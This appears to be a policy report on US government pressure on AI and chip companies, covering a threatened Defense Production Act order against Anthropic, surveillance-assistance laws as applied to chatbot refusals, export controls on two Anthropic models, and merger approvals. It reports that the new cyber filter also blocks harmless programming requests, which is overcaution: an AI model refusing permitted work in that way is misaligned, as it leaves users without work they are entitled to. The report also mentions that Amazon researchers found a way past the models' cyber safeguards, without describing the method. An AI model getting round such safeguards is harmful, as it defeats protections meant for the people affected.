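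This reply answers the objection if the danger lay in Anthropic's contract, because an order that removed the restrictions would also remove the danger. It doesn't work for sabotage, because ordering Anthropic to train a new model would have been reckless if the Pentagon really believed the company might hide harmful behaviour in it. The reply also makes the designation harder to justify, because Hegseth had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and he would need to explain why a DPA order did not qualify.

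### A threat the Pentagon did not carry out

The Pentagon never issued the order. On 26 February, two days after the meeting, its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the Pentagon would end the partnership and designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if the company did not agree by the deadline. The Associated Press took this as a sign that officials were backing away from the DPA. The next day, Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it", as quoted in Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026). An order compelling the company to supply that technology would then have been hard to justify.

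Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, told a House committee on 4 March that the Pentagon had "invoked" the Act. But his office introduced the speech in *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026) by saying only that Hegseth had threatened to invoke it.

There appears to be no public report of a later DPA order or threat against an AI developer. The administration has continued to use the Act for other purposes. In October, it announced $150 million to increase petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. That measure pays companies to produce more rather than forcing them to accept an order.

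A threat can be useful even if the law behind it is doubtful. Baker has written that having a power available is sometimes enough for the government to get a result through consultation. Rozenshtein argued that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat changed Anthropic's behaviour. The threat did not persuade Anthropic to drop the two restrictions. Rozenshtein wrote the day after the meeting, and by then other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, so this threat is unlikely to explain their decisions.

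### Renewal, and an attempt to protect AI developers

The dispute broke out while Congress was considering whether to renew the Act. Most of its powers are temporary, and they lapsed in October and November 2025 before Congress restored them. The annual defence law passed in December extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

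Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). A week later, Liccardo proposed an amendment to the House bill to renew the Act that would have barred agencies from blacklisting firms that refuse to deploy high-risk technology in ways that could harm U.S. citizens. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it 25 to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

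The vote followed party lines. Warren Davidson, a Republican from Ohio, said the amendment was "out of place" in a law that usually had bipartisan support, and that Congress had not yet worked out its approach to AI. The committee's chairman, French Hill, said the Act should be about managing scarcity. He also argued that the government will always buy things for uses that somebody objects to, and that this does not make it punitive. His remark about scarcity could also be used to argue against using the Act to change a vendor's terms. The amendment dealt with blacklisting, so it might not have stopped an order compelling Anthropic to supply Claude.

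The committee approved the renewal bill, H.R. 7688, by 41 votes to none on 15 April. It would extend the Act to September 2031 and allow the president to use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public-health emergency. The existing conditions, which do not require him to declare an emergency, would still apply. The change would have made Hegseth's threat only slightly harder to carry out, because the president can declare a national emergency himself. By mid-August, no senator had introduced a matching bill.

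For now, Congress has settled for a short extension. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted in August for a temporary funding bill, would move the act's expiry date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the funding law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The October fuel announcement suggests that the final law kept the extension.

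If the Act lapses in December, agencies will not be able to issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. They could arguably still place rated orders under a framework contract that already has a rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. An AI vendor with such a contract might therefore still receive a compulsory order after the lapse.

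## Do laws on compelled technical assistance reach AI providers?

Besides supply powers such as the Defense Production Act, many governments have laws that compel companies to help investigators, usually by handing over messages or opening a locked device. These laws probably cover most companies that run a chatbot when officials want a user's data. They are much less useful for making a company remove a use restriction, because most require help only with collecting information under a warrant or similar authority.

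A hypothetical case shows the difference. A company runs a chatbot on its own servers and keeps its customers' conversations. Investigators looking into an arson serve the company with an order to hand over a suspect's chats (the logs order). The investigators also use the chatbot themselves. When one of them asks it to name every person in photographs of the crowd near the fire, it refuses because the company forbids that use. The investigators then seek an order that would make the company disable the refusal on their account (the refusal order).

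The logs order requires the company to hand over data it already holds, while the refusal order requires it to change how its product behaves, even though the investigators already have the photographs. The table shows how the wording of each law applies to the two orders.

| Law | Who must help | Logs order | Refusal order | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Writs Act (US) | Anyone close enough to the case | Possible, rarely needed | Unlikely | Court may seal |
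| Wiretap-assistance law (US) | Telephone and broadband carriers | No | No | Duty is public |
| Section 702 (US) | Communications and computing services | Yes, for foreigners abroad | No | Classified |
| Investigatory Powers Act (UK) | Telecommunications operators, broadly defined | Yes, with a warrant | Unlikely | Yes |
| Assistance and Access Act (Australia) | Most online services with Australian users | Yes, with a warrant | Arguable | Yes |
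| Intelligence and cybersecurity laws (China) | All organisations | Yes | Possible | Yes |

The best-known public orders under these laws went to a telephone company and to Apple. None required an AI developer to remove a use restriction. A developer that received such an order might be forbidden to reveal it, so the industry's silence is weak evidence of whether any have been issued.

### The All Writs Act and the locked iPhones

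The All Writs Act, which dates in substance from 1789, lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". The Act is not limited to particular industries, so an AI company could not avoid it by arguing that it is not the kind of company the law covers. But courts can use the Act only to help carry out something they already have the power to do, such as enforce a search warrant.

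The main test comes from *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), a case that arose from a gambling investigation. In 1976 the FBI had a court order to attach pen registers, devices that record the numbers dialled, to two telephones in New York. The telephone company refused to lease the spare lines that agents needed to hide the devices. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the company had to help, though it warned that "unreasonable burdens may not be imposed" on third parties.

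The facts favoured the FBI. Suspects were using the company's lines, and the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. It already used pen registers for its own billing, and the FBI had to pay for the work. Agents had also searched for four days without finding another place to attach the devices.

Courts now ask how closely the company is connected to the crime and the investigation, how heavy a burden the order would impose, and how necessary the company's help is. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein applied these factors in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (2016), which concerned an iPhone that drug agents had seized from a suspect in New York. Apple had agreed to unlock phones under court orders at least 70 times before, but this time the judge asked for its views before ruling, and it objected.

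Orenstein refused to order Apple to help. He found that none of the three factors justified making the company work for the government against its will. He also held that the Act could not grant a power that Congress had considered but not adopted. According to Just Security, a legal website, he counted the damage to Apple's reputation as part of the burden.

Two weeks earlier, a federal court in California had issued a more demanding order to Apple. The FBI wanted new software, signed by Apple, that would disable security features on an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting, so that agents could guess the passcode. In a filing reposted by HackerNoon, government lawyers argued that all three factors supported the order. *All Powerful?* (Zottola, 2021) argues that the request fails the test.

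The government appealed Orenstein's ruling on 7 March 2016, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*. That spring it dropped both cases after getting into the phones without Apple's help. No higher court decided whether a judge can make a company write software it objects to.

Investigators rarely need the All Writs Act to get chat logs. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets them use a warrant to get stored messages from online services, and a company that stores and processes its customers' text probably counts as such a service.

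An order to override the chatbot's refusal would be hard to justify. Police can examine the photographs themselves or use other face-recognition software, so the refusal does not stop them from carrying out a warrant. The chatbot company has no connection to the arson. The best-known objection to the order would be the burden on the company, which would depend on the work required. Switching off a filter for one account might take as little effort as leasing a spare telephone line. Retraining the model would be closer to what the FBI wanted from Apple.

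A vendor would find it harder to defend a refusal that blocks access to evidence. Suppose police seize a suspect's laptop under a warrant, and an AI assistant on it controls access to his files and refuses to open them for anyone else. The refusal then works like a passcode, and the vendor may be the only company able to remove it. A judge could find the vendor's help necessary, although the order would still concern access to data.

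### The wiretap law's exemption

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) regulates product design by requiring telecommunications carriers to build networks that let officials with legal authority intercept a customer's calls. Regulators later extended the law to broadband and some internet-calling services.

CALEA exempts "information services", which it defines to include generating, storing and processing information through telecommunications. A chatbot fits that description well. The law also bars officials from requiring a specific design, even from a carrier. CALEA therefore supports neither the logs order nor the refusal order, though a broadband company carrying the suspect's traffic might still have to help intercept it.

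The exemption may also protect AI companies under the All Writs Act. Apple (2016) argued in its April brief in the New York case that Congress had set out the only ways courts could compel help with access to communications. Techdirt's *Judge In Different Apple Case Says That All Writs Act Doesn't Mean* (2016) noted that Judge Orenstein's ruling closely followed Apple's argument that other laws, mainly CALEA, displaced the All Writs Act.

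If that is right, a court could not use the All Writs Act to impose a duty on information services that Congress had exempted them from. The government can reply that an exemption from designing networks for wiretaps has little bearing on a single order in a single case. The Supreme Court's 1977 decision supports this reply, because the wiretap statute then in force did not cover pen registers and the Court still required the telephone company to assist.

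### Foreign-intelligence directives

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without a court order for each target. A special court approves the government's procedures for up to a year at a time. Officials then issue classified directives ordering "electronic communication service providers" to help.

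Before 2024, the definition of a provider covered telephone companies, messaging services, computer storage and processing services offered to the public, and other communications companies with access to messages. In April 2024, Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the new category excludes only dwellings, community facilities, public accommodations such as hotels, and places that serve food.

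In the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), the Senate intelligence committee called the change a "technical modification" to keep up with technology. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group, told Congress that it reaches a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations (Goitein, 2026). Restore the Fourth, also a civil-liberties group, published legislative text that would confine the new category to the type of service at issue in two earlier court opinions. The released opinions are redacted, so most companies would learn little from that limit about whether the law covered them.

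A company that runs a chatbot was probably already covered, because it stores and processes customers' text on its servers. The wider definition removes much of the remaining doubt and could also cover the owner of a data centre that the company rents. A developer that delivers a model but cannot access the machines running it, as with Claude Gov, would have little to hand over.

If the arson suspect were a foreigner abroad with foreign-intelligence value, a Section 702 directive could require the provider to hand over his chats. The government may not use Section 702 to target Americans, though it may also collect their messages to a foreign target. Section 702 would not cover the refusal order, because a directive has to help agencies acquire information, and naming faces in photographs they already have would not do that.

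Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that providers must still comply with existing directives until those expire, and that they remain protected from lawsuits for doing so. Refusal can cost a company $250,000 a day, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026).

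In March, the special court reportedly renewed its approval for a year. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The debate over renewal has mostly been about whether officials need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House voted 235 to 191 in April to extend the law to 2029, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 in June against taking up the bill.

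In November, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said renewal this year would have to be part of a larger bill. Senator Dick Durbin doubted it could pass at all. Another Senate bill would narrow the definition of a provider, the category that matters to AI companies. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each foreign target once the current approval expires.

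### The British order to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a technical capability notice. The campaign group Liberty (2026) explains that the notice compels the company to change its services so that the state can use its surveillance powers. Officials still need separate authority, such as a warrant, to obtain a particular person's data. The notice has to be necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it.

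The Act covers telecommunications services broadly, including those that help people create, manage or store communications. Its definition of a communication includes signals between a person and a thing. Conversations with a chatbot therefore probably count as communications, as would many requests sent through a model API, the connection that lets other companies' software use a model.

In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a notice about iCloud, Apple's online storage service. An optional iCloud feature, Advanced Data Protection, encrypted backups, photographs and other files so that even Apple could not read them. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that the notice required Apple to "remove electronic protection where practicable" and to remain able to disclose stored data from users anywhere in the world. The court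 assumed these details for the sake of argument, because the government would not confirm that the notice existed.

Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users in February 2025. According to EFF (2025), a digital-rights group, Apple had to choose between building a way in and blocking the feature in Britain. British users lost some protection, but Apple did not have to build a way in that could endanger customers elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* reports that iMessage and FaceTime remained end-to-end encrypted.

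Apple also challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal let the public know who the parties were and what the case was about. Liberty and another campaign group, Privacy International, also brought a claim.

American officials objected to the British demand. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, limited to British users. The Trump administration had thus opposed a foreign demand to change an American product six months before Hegseth threatened Anthropic, although its stated concern was Americans' private data.

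The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026, according to Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges hearing the case. On 19 November they ruled that the parties could publicly confirm that Apple had received a notice. Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, explains that the government had failed to show any harm to national security. The judges inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the press. The government had also allowed Apple to brief members of the US administration.

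The ruling did not decide whether the notice is lawful or reveal its full contents. The parties expect a hearing on the main dispute in the first half of 2027. Until then the government does not have to withdraw the notice, and Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable to British users, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

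Apple argues, among other things, that the Act does not let the government dictate which security features a company offers its customers, according to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*. If the tribunal disagrees, a chatbot company that encrypts conversations so that only users can read them could receive a similar notice. It would then have to weaken the product or, like Apple, withdraw the feature. A company that can already read its customers' chats would receive a warrant for the logs instead.

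Even a complete victory for the government would do little to justify the refusal order. A notice supports surveillance powers such as interception, and the chatbot's refusal does not stop the police from obtaining communications. The Home Secretary would have to argue that a power covered by the Act includes analysing photographs the police already hold.

Secrecy would make such an argument hard for outsiders to contest. Section 255(8) of the Act restricts what a company may disclose about a notice, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*. The public learned about Apple's notice through leaks and then through the tribunal. If an AI company quietly complied with a notice, its customers might be unable to find out why a safeguard had changed.

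### Australia's bar on systemic weaknesses

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 applies to "designated communications providers", a term that includes companies whose online services have at least one user in Australia, as well as many software suppliers. Providers of most public chatbots and model APIs available there would probably qualify.

Officials can request a company's help or compel it. A technical assistance notice requires a company to use abilities it already has, while a technical capability notice can require it to build new ones. Both notices must relate to national security or serious crime, and the help must be reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. Disclosing a notice without authorisation is a crime.

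The Act forbids notices that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into encryption or another form of electronic protection. A systemic weakness is one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness introduced only into technology connected with a particular person. This exception is hard to apply to a shared service, because a change designed for one suspect's account could reach other accounts through a mistake or theft.

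Investigators would still need a warrant to get the chat logs, because the Act does not let a notice replace one. The order to disable the refusal is more likely to succeed in Australia than in Britain or the United States. The Act's list of possible help includes modifying the characteristics of a service, and arson is a serious crime. A refusal to name faces is not obviously a form of electronic protection, so the ban on systemic weaknesses might not apply. A vendor could argue that "assistance" means help with access to information, and that disabling its own safety rule for police is disproportionate. These objections are reasonable, but they depend more on judgement than CALEA's clear exemption does.

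### China's general duty to assist

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state-security agencies. Network operators include companies that provide services online, so a Chinese chatbot company would almost certainly be one.

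Neither law lists the technical steps that officials may demand or includes anything like Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses. The logs order would therefore be straightforward. The refusal order also looks possible if officials described it as support for an investigation. A company could in theory object by citing the phrase "in accordance with the law", but it would have difficulty testing that objection before a court independent of the state.

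Chinese officials may not need these laws to change a model's behaviour. Rules on generative AI that took effect in 2023 regulate what services offered to the public may produce, and require providers to give regulators technical support during inspections. A regulator can therefore object to a model's refusal during ordinary supervision, without issuing an order in a criminal or intelligence case.

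## Has export licensing been used as leverage over AI and chip companies?

The Trump administration has used export licensing to win concessions from chip companies and Anthropic. In 2025 it agreed to license certain sales to China by the American AI chip designers Nvidia and AMD in return for a share of the revenue. In June 2026 it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, then lifted them after the company strengthened a safeguard. Neither episode made a company drop a restriction on how its products are used, but export licensing is unusually easy for the government to use and hard for companies to challenge.

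### How a licence requirement works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of them. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the reason it is controlled and its destination. BIS reviews some applications with a presumption of denial and others case by case.

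BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment, and the government does not publish the letter. Officials have used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not need those departments' formal approval (S&P Global, 2026).

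A company may need an export licence even if nothing leaves the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States legally counts as an export to that person's home country (a deemed export). A chip designer in Texas would need to check the rules for India before showing controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer in the same office. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

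Courts have little power to review these decisions because ECRA exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act. A company could not bring the kind of arbitrary-action claim that Anthropic won against the Pentagon in California. It could still argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or a clear and specific prohibition in the statute (Dong 2026, *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*). In two earlier challenges to BIS's authority, the plaintiffs could not identify such a prohibition. A company that expects to need more licences also has a reason not to sue the office that grants them.

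### Nvidia, AMD and a share of Chinese sales

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell the H20 and the MI308 to China. Each company had designed its chip to comply with earlier export controls. Officials told Nvidia that the requirement addressed the risk of H20s ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that it would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

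By July the companies had announced that the US government would let them resume sales. In August, Trump confirmed that they would give the government 15% of their revenue from sales in China in exchange for licences. According to Newsday, he said he had first wanted 20% and called the H20 chip "obsolete". Tom's Hardware reported that the White House was still working out whether the arrangement was legal.

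Nvidia's payment did nothing to reduce the risk officials had described in April, that the H20 could strengthen a Chinese supercomputer. There was little reason to require a licence at all if the chip was obsolete. Jennifer Lind, an international relations specialist at Dartmouth College, told Fortune (2025) that political whim seemed to be replacing careful judgements about Chinese military power.

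In December 2025 Trump extended the approach to Nvidia's more powerful H200, this time for 25%. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes how the government put this into effect in January. On 14 January, Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on the H200 and similar chips, but exempted those for American data centres, research, start-ups and many other domestic uses. The next day, BIS began reviewing sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States tested the chips first.

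The two rules work together. A $10 million batch of H200s made in Taiwan has to be tested in the United States before it can go to China. The importer owes $2.5 million when the chips arrive in the United States, but would owe nothing if they were going to a data centre in Ohio.

The H200 terms were in force when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them on 23 March 2026. It is unclear whether Nvidia or AMD paid the 15%, or how much the H200 tariff has raised.

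### The export-tax objection

The Constitution bars taxes and duties on "Articles exported from any State." ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. Critics argue that both arrangements violate these rules because the companies had to pay to export.

The government may charge exporters for services it provides, but the fee must bear some relation to the service. A fee set as a percentage of a chip's value does not, because a more expensive chip takes no more work to license. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, also argued that an unconstitutional tax does not become lawful because the companies agreed to it.

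The best defense of the 15% payment is that many of the chips go from Taiwan to China without passing through an American state, so they may fall outside the constitutional ban, as CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* points out. This does not answer the objection under ECRA, which bans fees and makes no exception for goods shipped from abroad. Several former officials pointed to that ban when the deal became public. One of them, Thea Kendler, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority for the deal was "murky", even if the companies had agreed to pay outside the licensing process.

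The government bases its tariff on the H200 on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court has recognised that this power includes tariffs. In his proclamation, Trump justified the tariff by saying that the United States depended too heavily on foreign chips. Supporters could add that the tariff falls on imports, that it might apply to some chips that stay in the country, and that a manufacturer could avoid it by making its chips for China in the United States.

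This defence is stronger than the one for the 15% payment because a statute supports it. But a tariff that exempts nearly all domestic uses does little to reduce dependence on foreign chips. Sending the H200s through the United States also weakens the geographic argument, since the chips now leave for China from an American state. A court would probably see a charge for permission to export if it looked at the practical effect, but it could uphold the charge as an import tariff if it looked at the legal form.

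A court may never rule on the charge. Nvidia has little reason to sue, because it could win a refund and then lose its licences. Dong thinks competitors, cloud companies and other customers for scarce chips could bring a case, because Trump's remarks suggest he would not have allowed the sales without payment. But a judge might cancel the charge and leave the licences in place, which would not help a competitor. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in January 2026, but they asked only to see its records.

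### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

Officials were already uneasy about who could use an earlier version of Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, but Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The White House says it first threatened export controls over access of this kind. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company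 had cut off the customer without any such threat (*They screwed us*, 2026).

On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

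The next day officials pressed Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without any details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said Amodei had refused. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality. By about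 10 p.m. both models were offline, while its other models remained available.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, but said this order did not meet that standard. It also said the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. In later tests, it found that several weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown the report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion.

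### Is using a chatbot an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials had never used such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

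The order applied both to people who work directly with the model's weights and to people who only use the model. Giving the weights to a Canadian researcher in Anthropic's San Francisco office probably counts as releasing technology. A Canadian paralegal who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code. BIS had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred.

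The government could reply that a foreign developer can learn a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked the power.

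Individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone develop an item that BIS already controls, such as a tool for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026) considered this argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public, and thought the legal framework was plausible on its face. Even under this argument, the government would have to justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, including help with a recipe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

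No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. An order that lasts less than three weeks can do a lot of commercial damage and end before a judge considers whether it was lawful.

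### The terms of release

Lutnick relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it. He wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when the government lifted the controls on both models, and it returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

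Anthropic had by then trained a new filter to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says it works in more than 99% of cases. When the filter stops a request, the service passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and some users complained about this within days, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported.

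Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work with the government, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic would have offered without the controls.

The episode also made sharing new models with the government look less voluntary for other developers. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. In July a congressman asked Kessler how he could make the next company take part. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that would rather not share a model early has to consider that BIS could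 limit its distribution, even though the executive order does not require early sharing.

### Was it punishment for the Pentagon dispute?

Given the timing, some observers suspected that the order continued the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic. The company was still fighting its supply-chain-risk designation in court, and Hegseth celebrated the export controls by writing that "every passing day proves" he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, noted that the government had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch and then acted within a day of a complaint from another company. Officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models.

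Officials' comments to reporters also suggest they were angry with Anthropic. One told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving the company another chance, and said, "They screwed us." Another source close to the administration's thinking said the solution might be a change of attitude. Anger and a company's attitude are odd reasons for an export control, which is supposed to depend on the risk from a product.

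Sacks and a White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but their denials carry limited weight because officials would be unlikely to admit to retaliation. The sequence of events is better evidence for their account. The complaint came from a major investor in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Concern about the models also crossed party lines. Steptoe reported that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said he agreed with the administration.

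The government's treatment of OpenAI supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in late June the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first. That suggests a wider policy on models with strong cyber abilities. But the government made this request before OpenAI's launch, whereas it had given Anthropic an order after Anthropic's launch. The request also came two weeks after that order, when officials had reason to show they were consistent.

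The strongest evidence against the punishment theory is what the government wanted from Anthropic. The Pentagon had demanded that the company remove restrictions on surveillance and weapons, but in June officials wanted it to make a safeguard stricter, and they lifted the controls once it did. There is no sign that they asked for an "any lawful use" clause or any change to the two restrictions. The Pentagon's designation also stayed in place after Fable 5 returned, so the settlement did not resolve the earlier dispute.

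An official who wanted to hurt Anthropic could still have used a real security concern to do it. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against the company or extreme caution about national security. The evidence better fits a third explanation, that officials had a genuine concern about the model and their distrust of Anthropic made them quicker to use a drastic remedy. The Pentagon dispute may well have added to that distrust, but no public evidence shows that it caused the order.

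## Have merger approvals, licences and antitrust been used to win political concessions?

In 2025, the US communications regulator approved two large mergers, each within two days of the buyer promising to end or avoid diversity programmes. One buyer also made promises about its news coverage. The competition regulator allowed a third merger under a settlement that limited how an advertising company could respond to publishers' political views. None of these deals concerned limits on the use of AI models, but AI developers also rely on investments and acquisitions that regulators can delay.

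### How a pending approval creates leverage

A merger agreement usually has a date after which either side can walk away, so a regulator can stop a deal just by delaying it. Suppose a bank has promised a company $10 billion to buy a rival, and the promise expires on 31 December. If the regulator hasn't finished its review by then, the buyer has to find new money, probably on worse terms, or give up. Agreeing to a request unrelated to the merger may cost the buyer much less than either.

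The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and telephone companies, has particularly strong leverage over mergers. A company cannot take over an FCC licence until the agency finds that the transfer serves the public interest, and the companies have to prove the benefits. The FCC can impose conditions or accept voluntary promises. If it still has doubts, it must send the application to a hearing. In 2023 its staff sent the sale of Tegna, a television company, to a hearing, partly because documents suggested job cuts. The companies abandoned the sale about three months later.

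The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, generally has to go to court to stop a merger before it closes. The companies can fight the lawsuit, but their merger agreement may expire before the case ends.

Courts rarely review the resulting terms. A company that has just won approval has little reason to sue, and one that settles with the FTC gives up its right to appeal. Outsiders must show that the deal harms them and that blocking it would help. In the Paramount case described below, the FCC found that none of the objectors had properly established a right to oppose the deal formally. As with export licences, a company that expects to need the regulator again has another reason to stay quiet.

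### What the 2025 orders required

The table separates what regulators ordered from what companies offered. DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.

| Deal | Political terms in the order | Company's promises | Legal ground | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skydance and Paramount | None, formally | No DEI programmes; varied viewpoints; ombudsman | Public interest | One commissioner |
| Verizon and Frontier | None, formally | End of DEI policies | Public interest | No commissioners' vote |
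| Omnicom and Interpublic | Limits on withholding advertising over political views | None beyond the order | Competition | None |

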